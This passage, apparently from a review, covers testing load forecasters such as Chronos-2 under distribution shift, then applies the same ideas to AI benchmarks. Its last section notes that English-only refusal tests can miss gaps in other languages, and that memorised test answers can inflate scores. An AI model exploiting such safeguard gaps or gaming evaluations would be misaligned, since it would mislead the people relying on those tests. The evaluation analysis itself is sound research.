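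The five models Za'ter and Hodge tested were older than Chronos-2 and received only past load, without weather. Missing weather can't be the main reason for their zero-shot errors, because three newer models that also used only past load had a MAPE between 2.9% and 4.0% in tests by Kaljevic and colleagues. Fine-tuning made the forecasts accurate without adding any inputs, so the Texan load zones were not too small to forecast well. The age of the models may matter, but one of the five was Chronos-Bolt, which clearly beat a forecast that repeated last week's load in most of ChandraMohan's day-ahead cases. Za'ter and Hodge did not report a persistence forecast, so it is hard to tell how bad their zero-shot errors are for this data.

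The most likely cause is the short context. Za'ter and Hodge used a context twice as long as the forecast, or two days, and a shorter one for models that couldn't accept that much data. At five-minute resolution, the model with the largest error could accept only 21 hours. A model that forecasts Monday's load from Saturday's and Sunday's has no weekday in its context. In Hertel and colleagues' test, Chronos-2 barely beat a persistence forecast with one week of context, but improved quickly with more. Obermeier and colleagues found that errors stopped falling once the context reached about 2,000 values, or three weeks of quarter-hourly data.

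A short context would also explain why fine-tuning helped so much in Texas, because fine-tuning could store in the weights what the context left out. With longer contexts, the results are mixed. Fine-tuning lowered Chronos-2's MAPE in New England from 3.44% to 3.23% when no future inputs were available. In *FETS Benchmark*, the fine-tuned version had the lowest error in 18% of comparisons, more than any other model. But fine-tuning improved the forecasts for only a minority of the series, and the median error was higher than the zero-shot version's. Obermeier and colleagues fine-tuned on one series at a time, while Chronos-2's developers recommend using a hundred or more. Fine-tuning also brings back the problem of outdated weights, because it fits the model to one particular regime.

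### Overlap between pre-training and test data

Developers gather pre-training data from public collections, and researchers often take test data from the same collections. A model that has trained on the test values may partly reproduce them from memory, and its score is then a poor measure of how well it will forecast new data.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark in which three of the test datasets had been used to pre-train some of the models. On those datasets, the pre-trained models' advantage in mean squared error was 47% to 184%. On the others, the best pre-trained model was ahead by only 0.3% to 14%. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so these percentages are presumably relative to the smaller error. In another study, the original Chronos had a percentage error of 4.9% on Spanish energy data, compared with 8.1% for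 the best model without pre-training, but Chronos had been pre-trained on that dataset.

Chronos-2's pre-training data included the earlier years of Hertel and colleagues' Portuguese series, but not the test months. This was the only one of their three datasets on which Chronos-2 had the lowest average error. The result isn't zero-shot, because the model had already been trained on data from these customers, which may have improved its forecasts.

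Overlap with the pre-training data probably doesn't explain the good results elsewhere. Kaas and colleagues tested models released before the feeder data appeared. Obermeier and colleagues found none of their datasets in the published lists of pre-training data. They also repeated the model comparison on the datasets least likely to have leaked, where Chronos-2 scored 0.38 and XGBoost 0.46. TabPFN-TS, which has never trained on real series, scored 0.39.

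### Unseen series and new regimes

A zero-shot test shows that a model can forecast a series it hasn't trained on. The context usually comes from the same regime as the test days, so the test may not involve any distribution shift. Obermeier and colleagues suggest that updating the context may make retraining unnecessary when conditions shift, but they did not test this systematically.

Spoek and colleagues ran the closest test, on a small district heating network in Munich that kept expanding between 2020 and 2024. They trained eight models on data from 2020 and used them for the next four years, once without changes and once with retraining whenever a drift detector gave an alarm. The alarms came 26 to 65 times a year, and each retraining used the previous year's data. Chronos-2 received the last 12 weeks of heat load. The table gives the day-ahead RMSE as a percentage of average load.

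| Year | Eight models, fixed | Eight models, retrained | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 2024 | 20.7% | 16.9% | 12.5% |

Chronos-2's lead over the fixed models grew from 5.4 to 8.2 percentage points, while its lead over the retrained ones stayed between 3.7 and 4.5 points. Its lead over the fixed models grew because they became outdated, and Chronos-2 adapted to the expansion about as well as models retrained every week or two. Its lead over the retrained models has another cause. Chronos-2 may be a better model, or it may have benefited from using a shorter history, since the retrained models still learned from a full year of data, much of it from before the latest change.

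The Munich network grew over several years, so the context had time to fill with new data. None of these studies tracks a model's errors day by day after a sudden, lasting break such as a lockdown.

Brief regimes such as holidays may hardly appear in the context, so they give some idea of how a model might perform in unfamiliar conditions. Chronos-2 forecast too much load for Good Friday 2024. Hertel and colleagues suspect the reason was that the previous holiday, 6 January, had fallen on a Saturday and barely affected load. The model also forecast too little load after the winter break, when demand returned to normal. Its longest context is 8,192 values, or 341 days of hourly data, so by Christmas the previous Christmas has just dropped out of the context. The retrained Transformer's training data included every Christmas since 2015. Extra inputs for school holidays and long weekends reduced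 Chronos-2's errors, but the neural networks trained on the local data were still more accurate.

A forecaster could run Chronos-2 on load data from March 2020 to see how quickly it adjusts. But the model dates from 2025, and its pre-training data may include load from other places during lockdowns, so its forecasts might rely on a pattern that no forecaster could have known at the time. TabPFN-TS would give a cleaner test because its pre-training data contains no real events.

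## Testing a forecaster on conditions unlike its training data

Predicting how well a model will forecast load with more heat pumps or in a colder winter requires a shifted test, in which the test data differ from the training data in the way that deployment data are expected to. Most published tests instead split the available records, and the choice of split determines what the resulting error means.

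| Test design | How it works | What the error estimates | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Draws test hours at random from the whole record | Accuracy at filling gaps in a known period | Accuracy in any later period |
| Chronological split | Trains on earlier data, tests on later data | Accuracy in one later period | Accuracy in other seasons or later regimes |
| Rolling origin | Repeats the chronological split at successive dates | Accuracy of a model together with its retraining schedule | Accuracy in regimes that haven't occurred yet |
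| Held-out regime | Keeps one kind of home, event or season out of training | Accuracy in that regime before any adaptation | Accuracy in regimes unlike it |
| Simulated future | Adds assumed equipment or events to recorded load | Accuracy if the assumptions are right | Errors caused by wrong assumptions |
| Live benchmark | Collects forecasts before the outcomes exist | Accuracy under working conditions | Accuracy in conditions that don't occur during the test |

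### How a random split leaks

Suppose a tester randomly sets aside 20% of the hours in a two-year record for testing and trains a model on the rest. On average, about 19 hours of every day end up in the training data. For 96% of test hours (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), the model has trained on the hour before, the hour after, or both.

On a snow day that closes the schools, a town's load might be 80 MW instead of the usual 100 MW. Suppose 19 of that day's hours are in the training data and the other five are in the test data. A model that can recognise the day, from its date or its unusual weather, learns the lower load from the 19 hours and predicts the other five nearly correctly. A day-ahead forecaster has no readings from that day and would be 20 MW too high.

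*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared random and chronological splits of second-by-second data from a Canadian coast guard ship. Under random splits, all six models did about as well on the test data as on the training data. Under a chronological split, the training and test scores of the models built from decision trees differed widely, and the ranking of the two families of models reversed. A tester who relies on a random split may therefore choose the wrong model and overestimate how well it will perform.

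Information can also leak between places. *RainCheck* (2026) predicted the next day's rainfall at weather stations in Bangladesh. A random forest that received only the station and the date explained 19% of the variance under a random split, 8% under a chronological split and none at stations it hadn't trained on. Under the random split, the model could learn from other stations' records that a particular date was wet.

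Homes share weather and public events. If a tester splits each home's record at a different date, one home's test period can overlap with another's training period, and the model may be tested on a lockdown it has already seen in other homes' data. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) therefore used a single split date for all the homes in a dataset. To avoid a similar overlap between locations, *Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting* (2026) held out 139 solar installations in groups that shared a weather-forecast location, so that no test installation had the same weather inputs as a neighbour in the training data.

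*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers, most of them on language technology, and finds similar warnings that random splits give optimistic results. It also concludes that the right split depends on the purpose. A random split is a reasonable test for an operator who wants to fill in missing meter readings.

### Splitting by time and by home

A chronological split stops later data from leaking into training, but the result depends on the test period, and the test usually covers the same customers as the training data. Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Behind-the-Meter Photovoltaic Visibility from Net Smart Meters*, separated the effects of new periods and new homes. Their models estimate how much solar power a home produced from its net load and the weather, rather than forecasting load. The data came from 299 homes around Sydney, of which 239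 were available for training. The table gives the mean absolute error in daylight for one of the best models.

| Homes | Earlier period | Final 183 days |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.123 kW | 0.104 kW |
| Not in the training data | 0.186 kW | 0.185 kW |

For familiar homes, the error was lower in the later period, probably because the season and sunshine were different, not because the model improves with age. Within the final 183 days, when the season was the same for both groups, the error was 78% higher for unfamiliar homes. Zheng and Wang drew the groups at random five times and averaged the results, so the unfamiliar homes are unlikely to have simply been harder to forecast.

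Across six models, the choice of test explained 78.6% of the variation in error, and the choice of model explained only 18.0%. But the models ranked in nearly the same order on familiar homes in the earlier period as on unfamiliar homes in the later one. The easier first test was therefore good enough for choosing a model here, unlike with the ship data, but it badly underestimated the error for new customers.

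A rolling-origin test depends less on a single period and can also evaluate a retraining schedule. On Hertel and colleagues' two German datasets, a Transformer retrained every month was more accurate than one trained once a year.

With enough forecasts, a tester can also group the errors by conditions such as temperature. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* collected 113,376 hourly forecasts for California in a rolling test and found that the mean error was only 3.4% higher above 30 °C. California has hot days every summer, so the model had probably trained on many of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the model would be in a heatwave hotter than any on record.

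Even with these splits, a pre-trained model may already have trained on the test data. ChandraMohan notes this problem with the Chronos models and the Portuguese meter data.

### Holding out a whole regime

A tester who expects more heat pumps can train a model on homes without them and test it on homes with them. To prepare for an extreme winter, the tester can leave the coldest winter on record out of the training data and test the model on it. Training a second model on other data from the held-out conditions, then comparing the two models' errors on the same test data, also gives the outdated-model loss.

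The lockdown studies in France and New York took models trained on data from before lockdown and tested them on data from after it began. Few other load studies reserve all the data from one set of conditions for testing.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2022) came close to testing a forecaster on conditions unlike its training data in *Optimal Adaptive Prediction Intervals for Electricity Load Forecasting in Distribution Systems*. They forecast intervals for the combined load of 251 London customers whose electricity price varied with the time of day. They trained on data from the same customers in one test and from 150 customers with a flat price in another. They scored the intervals with the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the load falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the load's distance from the interval.

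Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on net load, which they created by subtracting wind power from load. In this test, training on the flat-price customers nearly doubled the scores of three of the four methods that did not update. Since the test data were the same, about half of each higher score is outdated-model loss. Their own method, which kept learning during the test, scored about the same after either kind of training.

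But the price may not be the main cause of the loss. Even if all the customers were identical, 251 of them would use about 1.7 times as much electricity as 150. One of the three methods built its interval from past loads at each hour, so the interval would be too low for the larger group on any tariff. A fairer test would have used groups of equal size. Both groups' data also came from 2013, so the test covers a change of customers rather than a change over time.

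*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network on unusual days. Before each forecast, the network gives more weight to past days whose conditions most resemble those of the day ahead. The researchers compared each day's load curve with those of the seven days before and after it, and classed the day as extreme if it differed from them by much more than usual. This rule might miss a day in the middle of a long cold spell, because its neighbours would be just as extreme.

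The abstract reports a mean squared error 22% below that of the strongest alternative, but the results table shows reductions of about 4% on data from PJM (0.95 against 0.99) and 9% on data from another North American utility (0.10 against 0.11). Rounding can't explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded values for the second dataset would give a reduction of about 17%. The training history also contained extreme days, so the test measures how well the network learns from rare examples, not how well it handles conditions absent from its training data.

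No study seems to have trained a load model at one level of solar panel, electric car or heat pump adoption and tested it at another. *KPF-AE-LSTM* (2022) covers sites where solar supplies between 0% and 50% of annual energy, but trains and tests a separate model at each site. The Haßfurt study also trains and tests a separate model for each of its scenarios. Any researcher with smart-meter data and a list of which homes have solar panels could run such a test.

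The closest evidence comes from Zheng and Wang, who applied their Sydney models to homes in Austin, Texas. Without fine-tuning, the lowest error was 0.515 kW. Fine-tuning on five Austin homes reduced the errors of all six models by 28% to 36%, and the lowest fell to 0.353 kW. Using ten homes instead of five made little further difference. Each test covered only three homes, and the study did not include a model trained on Austin data alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from starting with Sydney models.

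A test on held-out conditions is less informative once the tester uses its results to choose a model's settings. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Time Series Foundation Models for Electrical Load Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned Chronos-2 on several load sources and tested it on eight others. Mean error fell 21%, from 0.0636 to 0.0504 of average load. But this figure uses whichever of four settings had the lowest test error on each series, which an operator could not know in advance. On two of the eight series, the original model was still better than any fine-tuned version.

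Real regimes also tend to differ in several ways at once. *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series* (2026) deals with this by replacing one input at a time when testing battery-control programs. Each test substitutes another site's load, another place's solar output or another year's prices and keeps everything else the same, so the tester can trace a loss of performance to a single input.

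### Reweighting the test data

A test set may contain only a few examples of a kind of home that will soon be common. Importance weighting uses them to estimate the error for the future mix of homes. Let *p*(*x*) be how often inputs *x* occur in the test data, *q*(*x*) how often they will occur in deployment, and *r*(*x*) the model's expected error at *x*. The expected error in deployment is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x) = E_p[w(x)\,r(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

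The tester multiplies each test error by a weight, *w*(*x*), and averages the results. Suppose 10% of 1,000 test homes have heat pumps, and the expected share in deployment is 40%.

| Homes | Number in test | Share in deployment | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heat pump | 900 | 60% | 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 | 0.04 kW² |
| With heat pump | 100 | 40% | 0.4/0.1 = 4 | 0.25 kW² |

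The ordinary average of the squared errors is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.061. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.124, which raises the RMSE from 0.25 to 0.35 kW. The RMSE rises because homes that are harder to forecast have become more common, while the model's accuracy for each kind of home is unchanged.

The new estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on 100 homes. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

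$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.67^2 + 100 \times 4^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 500$$

The weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average over 500 homes, assuming errors vary equally among homes with and without heat pumps. If they vary more among homes with heat pumps, which is likely, the average is less precise. The effective sample size also falls quickly as heat pumps become rarer in the test homes. It would be 279 if 5% of the homes had heat pumps and 61 if 1% did.

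Importance weighting is valid under two conditions. The first is that *P*(*y*|*x*) stays the same, so that future homes with heat pumps resemble those in the test. The Flemish homes with heat pumps were probably newer and better insulated than most. If the forecaster's squared error is 0.40 on homes that get heat pumps later, the true average will be 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.184 instead of the estimated 0.124. A tester could correct for this by including insulation in *x*, if some of the test homes with heat pumps are badly insulated.

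The second condition is that everything that will occur in deployment also occurs in the test data. If no test home has a heat pump, the weight for homes with heat pumps has a zero in the denominator, and there is no error to multiply by it. The condition also applies to combinations. After a mild winter, the test data may include 100 homes with heat pumps but no readings from them at −10 °C.

For this reason, weighting can't help an operator who forecasts only a town's total load. If 10% of homes had heat pumps throughout the record, it contains no day when 40% did. The operator could add up readings from individual homes, 40% of them with heat pumps, but that total would be simulated.

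### What a simulated future assumes

Simulation can supply test data for conditions that nobody has measured, but the tester has to assume what people will buy, how they will use it and how software will control it.

*Integrated Investment and Policy Planning for Power Systems via Differentiable Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a simple generator with explicit assumptions about the load from electric cars and heat pumps. It adds electric cars to recorded load as a bell-shaped curve centred on 6 p.m. and up to 75% as high as the current yearly peak. A setting for flexible charging widens the curve and moves its centre by up to five hours. Heat pumps add a load that depends on temperature and can reach twice the current yearly peak. Testing a model only with inflexible charging would not show how well it forecasts load in a city where cars charge at 11 p.m.

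The rules for when batteries charge can matter even more. Suppose 500 of 1,000 homes have the median German battery, which can charge at 7 kW. At three in the morning, the homes together use 500 kW. The batteries add nothing to this load if they store only solar power, but they add 3,500 kW if they all charge from the grid because electricity is cheapest at that hour.

Many simulations also place equipment at random. *BOOST-RPF* (2026), which predicts how power flows through a grid, randomly assigned solar panels to 40% of homes in a simulated village, electric cars to 20% and heat pumps to 15%. But *Forecasting Residential Heating and Electricity Demand with Scalable, High-Resolution, Open-Source Models* (2025) cites evidence that heat pump adoption depends on geography, climate and housing type, so adoption is likely to be similar among neighbours.

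The effect is largest on a single street. Take 20 streets of 50 homes, with heat pumps in 40% of all homes. If every home is equally likely to have one, most streets have 17 to 23 heat pumps. If the heat pumps are all in new housing, eight streets might have 50 each and the others none. At 3 kW per heat pump, roughly the Hamelin figure, they add about 60 kW to a typical street's peak if they are spread at random, and 150 kW to each of the eight streets if they are clustered. The town's total is the same either way, so a test on the total would not detect the difference.

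Whoever builds a simulator also decides what counts as a correct forecast. *ElecLoad* represents events in some of its test cases by changing the recorded load by an assumed amount at an assumed time. A forecasting agent that makes the same assumptions as the researchers will score well on these cases, whether or not real customers would react that way. Other cases leave the load unchanged and include only news of irrelevant events, to test whether the agent ignores it.

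Testing the model on several simulated futures makes the results less dependent on any one set of assumptions. If the model fails in only one of them, it is worth checking whether real customers' electricity use is moving toward that scenario.

### Weather data that arrives too late

Tests on past data often give the model the weather that actually occurred, whereas an operator has only a forecast. Suppose a model's RMSE is 100 MW with exact temperatures, load rises by 50 MW for each degree of cold, and the temperature forecast has an RMSE of 2 °C. The temperature errors alone cause load errors of 50 × 2 = 100 MW. If the two sources of error are independent, the RMSE in operation is

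$$\sqrt{100^2 + 100^2} \approx 141 \text{ MW}$$

The test made the model look much more accurate than it would be in use. Such a test can also rank the wrong model first, because models that rely heavily on the weather lose more accuracy when the weather inputs are wrong. On all three of Kaljevic and colleagues' datasets, fine-tuned Chronos-2 beat TimesNet with exact future inputs but lost to it when those inputs contained noise of a typical size.

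How much this matters depends on the load. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) found that temperature hardly improved forecasts for low-voltage networks, whether the models used actual or forecast temperatures. That result probably won't hold for streets with many heat pumps.

Other inputs can also arrive too late. Hertel and colleagues warn that their forecast errors may be "unrealistically low" in part because they assumed immediate access to meter readings, which can take hours or days to arrive. *Energy-Arena* (Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that predicted electricity prices using public forecasts of wind and solar power. Those forecasts appear after six in the evening, but the market whose prices the studies were predicting closes at noon. To avoid such mistakes, a tester has to store each input as it stood when the forecaster would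 have needed it.

### Live benchmarks

Energy-Arena avoids the problem by accepting forecasts only before the outcomes exist, so no model can have trained on the test data and nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the result. For day-ahead load, participants submit forecasts before noon for every interval of the next day. The platform scores them when the measurements arrive and publishes average errors over periods from one day to a year.

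Participants run their own models and may use private data, such as a commercial weather forecast. The platform can't check what they used, so a good score may reflect better data rather than a better model.

Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026) remove this uncertainty in *EnergyBench* by running all the models themselves. At 11:30 each day, half an hour before the market closes, they save one set of public data, including the latest available weather forecasts. Every model then uses this data to forecast load, prices, wind and solar power in up to six European market zones. The drawback is that nobody can enter a model that needs private data.

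The first results cover 32 days, from 2 October to 2 November 2026. Seven pre-trained models that accept weather inputs directly ran with and without weather data. The weather data cut their overall error by 44% to 51%, but its effect on their load error ranged only from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. October is mild in much of Europe, so the effect on load could be larger in January, when more heating is on.

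The two pre-trained models closest in accuracy to the grid operators' own load forecasts had 4% and 6% more error than those forecasts, which is within the margin of uncertainty. They did slightly better than the operators in Belgium, the Netherlands and the German zone, but had 41% to 59% more error in France.

Live tests have their own sources of error. On several days, the Danish operator's published load forecast ended at about 11 a.m. with a zero, which the software read as zero load for the rest of the day. Genov and colleagues discarded those forecasts. They also chose which comparisons to report after seeing the results, but anyone can repeat the analysis on the public data.

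A live benchmark can't test a model on an extreme winter until one occurs. But if it is already collecting forecasts when the next sudden change comes, it will record what each forecaster predicted on the first day. The studies of the 2020 lockdowns had to reconstruct such forecasts after the outcome was known.

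## Testing AI systems for the conditions of their use

A load forecaster can compare tomorrow's inputs with the training data because each input is a short list of numbers, such as the temperature and the hour. The input to a language model is text, and no short list captures everything in a request that affects the answer. Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people then use the model for their own requests. Testers therefore first need to know how much those requests differ from the benchmark tasks.

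### Test prompts and real requests

AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts) test whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared both with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. Kaur turned each text into numbers using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, and a small neural network, which assigns similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings.

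| Average similarity | TF-IDF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This ratio alone is weak evidence of a mismatch, because people ask chatbots about many different topics, and real queries may be as dissimilar to one another as they are to the prompts. Two measures that compare whole collections also showed a difference between the benchmarks and the queries. But the two benchmarks differed from each other (0.014 to 0.022) about as much as they differed from the queries (0.014 to 0.020), so even two tests of the same property cover different requests.

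A safety benchmark should differ from ordinary use, just as a test on the coldest winter should differ from an ordinary January. Kaur's queries represent ordinary use, in which deliberate attacks are rare. AdvBench could differ greatly from these queries and still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether it does, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

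Without such a collection, a perfect score is evidence only about the kinds of prompts tested. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 independent prompts, its rate of harmful responses to prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. But a model that refuses every harmful request in English and none in Welsh would also get a perfect score on an all-English benchmark, whatever share of attackers write in Welsh.

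Even for prompts of the tested kind, the 0.57% figure may be too low. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The hourly errors in the Haßfurt study were not independent either.

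### Whether rankings carry over

A benchmark that gives the wrong failure rates may still rank models correctly. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of six benchmarks for AI agents that found correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. The paper proposes judging a benchmark by its predictive validity, the correlation between the ranking of models on its own tasks and their ranking on tasks outside it.

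Two sound benchmarks can have a low correlation, since an agent that writes good code may be bad at customer service. New tasks of the same kind make a fairer test. Patel and colleagues report such a test from an industrial maintenance competition with 149 teams, where the organisers scored entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones.

| Track | Teams compared | Correlation of public and hidden ranks |
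|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 |

The execution result is weak grounds for alarm, because with only 13 teams the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is firmer. The public ranking partly carried over to the hidden scores, although the average hidden score was 11.3 points below the public one. The 20 teams shared only eight different public scores, and so many ties probably lowered the correlation.

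Test results seem to carry over much better between tasks of the same type. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from images, produced model rankings that only roughly matched those of three general benchmarks, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.67. Results on its spatial planning tasks agreed much more closely with results on the physical tasks of SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which agents act step by step, with a correlation of 0.895 across the 12 models tested on both. The paper singles out this pair from several, so the figure may slightly overstate the agreement.

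Even a perfect rank correlation only helps a buyer choose between models. In the Sydney solar study, the models ranked in nearly the same order on unfamiliar homes, but one of the best had a much higher error there. A hospital or a bank also needs to know how often the chosen model will fail.

### The software around the model

People rarely use a language model on its own. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write its behaviour in use as

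$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding around it (instructions, memory, search and tools), and *C* is the context, such as the users and the oversight. In their example, two clinics use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to it. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it answers. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two clinics, much as a forecaster who knows only a home battery's size can't tell when it will charge.

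Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four scaffolds, ranging from a plain chatbot to instructions to help users check the answer. Raters scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for verification support, which includes stating assumptions and uncertainties, without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. The checking instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold, and Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot.

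Claude's gain partly reflects the test's design, because the scaffold included instructions to produce the behaviour that the raters scored. GPT-4o may also have changed, but by too little to detect with only 15 transcripts for each combination of model and scaffold. The contrast between the models is the useful result, because a company that improves one model with a scaffold can't assume the same scaffold will improve its replacement.

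The experiment covers one aspect of alignment (how well a system acts as people intend). In a separate audit of 16 benchmarks, Vishwarupe and colleagues found none that scores verification support, so their scores would not reveal even a change as large as Claude's. Every deployment differs, so testing whole systems could leave nothing to compare between developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing all models with the same few scaffolds and reporting which ones. This makes the comparison fair, but a company with its own scaffold still has to run its own test.

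### Weighting scores for a deployment

If the tester knows what mix of requests to expect, importance weighting can adjust a benchmark score as it did the error for homes with heat pumps. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive a deployment-weighted score in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. Each test item has a profile, such as its subject and difficulty, and the weights depend on how common each profile is in use and in the benchmark.

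Take a company that wants a model for technical support:

| Questions | Share of benchmark | Share in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Troubleshooting | 20% | 70% | 60% |

The benchmark score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, and the deployment-weighted score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%.

The method assumes that accuracy for each profile is the same in use as in the test. If customers leave out details that the test questions include, accuracy on troubleshooting might be 45%, and true overall accuracy would be 58.5%. The assumption is harder to meet for text than for electricity load. Two requests with the same subject and difficulty can differ in language, clarity and the length of the conversation before them, and any of these can affect the answer.

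Weighting also needs enough scored answers of each kind, and expert scoring is expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a few expert scores with cheap signals for every item, such as another model's rating of the answer. Suppose experts check 50 of 500 troubleshooting answers and find 60% correct. The other model's average rating is 0.70 for those 50 answers but 0.65 for all 500, which suggests that the 50 were slightly better than average. The estimate is then

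$$0.60 - \beta\,(0.70 - 0.65)$$

where β is how much correctness tends to rise with the rating. If β is 0.8, the estimate is 56%. A rating that is always 0.2 too high does no harm, because the subtraction removes it. Zhang and colleagues tested this correction on eight benchmarks for separate profiles, such as one level of difficulty. They derived the deployment-weighted version only in theory, so their experiments do not show how close it comes to a model's accuracy in real use.

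Some benchmark scores depend on the mix of questions much more than others. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped questions that a model responds to similarly, then made the groups more equal by removing questions that were too much alike. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly changed, while scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often changed significantly. The study did not match the mix to the questions that a hospital's staff ask, but a score that changes this easily needs a breakdown by type of question before anyone relies on it.

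### Tests that the model may have seen

Weighting can't correct a score that comes from memorised answers. Dhar and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a model has trained on a benchmark when its developer doesn't disclose the training data. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what a tester can still learn if the developer may have had the whole test.

In Talwar's setting, the developer and the tester both receive *n* examples with correct answers, drawn from the distribution *D* of inputs that the model will receive in use. The developer may build any model from them. The tester sees the model's answers to the *n* examples and estimates its average score over *D*. A score is evaluable for a class of distributions if some estimation method works for every distribution in the class. For a method to work, the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate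 that any model could cause must both, on average, shrink to zero as *n* grows.

Memorisation makes such testing difficult. A developer could store the correct answers to the *n* test inputs and have the model guess on everything else. This model would get a perfect score but be useless in deployment if inputs rarely repeat, and the tester couldn't distinguish it from a model that is right everywhere.

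If a few inputs make up most of the use, a tester can rely on the test again. Let *a*<sub>t</sub> be the probability that an input falls outside the *t* most common ones. Talwar calls a distribution amenable if *a*<sub>t</sub> approaches zero as *t* grows, and proves that reliable evaluation without fresh examples is possible only for distributions close to a distribution with few distinct inputs. Amenability excludes very little, because all finite texts could be numbered in a list, so some finite set of them always covers nearly all use. The size of that set matters because the number of examples the tester needs grows with it.

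Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot. Many passengers ask the price of a monthly pass, and a model that has memorised the price answers them correctly. Removing this question from the test because it appears in the training data would make the test less like the chatbot's real use.

The proof uses a cautious tester, who notes which inputs appear in one part of the sample and then scores the other part, counting any input not on that list as a failure. If *k* inputs cover all but a share γ of use and each has one correct answer, the estimate is within 3α + γ of the truth, except with probability 2δ, when

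$$n = \frac{k \ln(k/\delta)}{\alpha} + \frac{2\,[\,k \ln(1 + 1/\alpha) + \ln(2/\delta)\,]}{\alpha^2}$$

Suppose 100 questions cover 95% of what passengers ask. With α and δ both at 0.05, the formula requires about 262,000 examples for an estimate within 20 percentage points. The number is so large because the guarantee must hold for every possible model, and the tester doesn't know in advance which questions are common. An agency with a log of passengers' questions could check the answers to those 100 questions by hand.

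General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. Talwar cites evidence that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 kinds of task. But requests to edit different letters need different answers, and a model that has memorised the answer to one may fail on another. The guarantee concerns repeated inputs, so it would apply to kinds of task only if success on one request implied success on similar ones.

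The theory's negative results rule out guarantees, but they don't make every score on an old benchmark wrong. Talwar notes that image classifiers did worse on new pictures than on the original test but ranked in largely the same order. A tester can also learn more by asking the model new questions. If a model is supposed to multiply by three, its answer for 20 minus its answer for 6 should equal its answer for 14, and a table of memorised answers would probably fail that check. Talwar proves that such checks help for some classes of functions, but few requests to a chatbot have such a regular structure.

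Load forecasters escape the problem because every hour brings a new input and, soon afterwards, the correct answer.

### Human baselines for each type of case

An accuracy of 80% could be excellent or poor, depending on how well people do on the same cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. 박 (2026) reports the results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, on the Korean news site iNews24. The last column is the system's skill score with the physicians as the baseline.

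| Cases | System | Physicians | Lead | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% | 47 points | 0.73 |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 0.62 |

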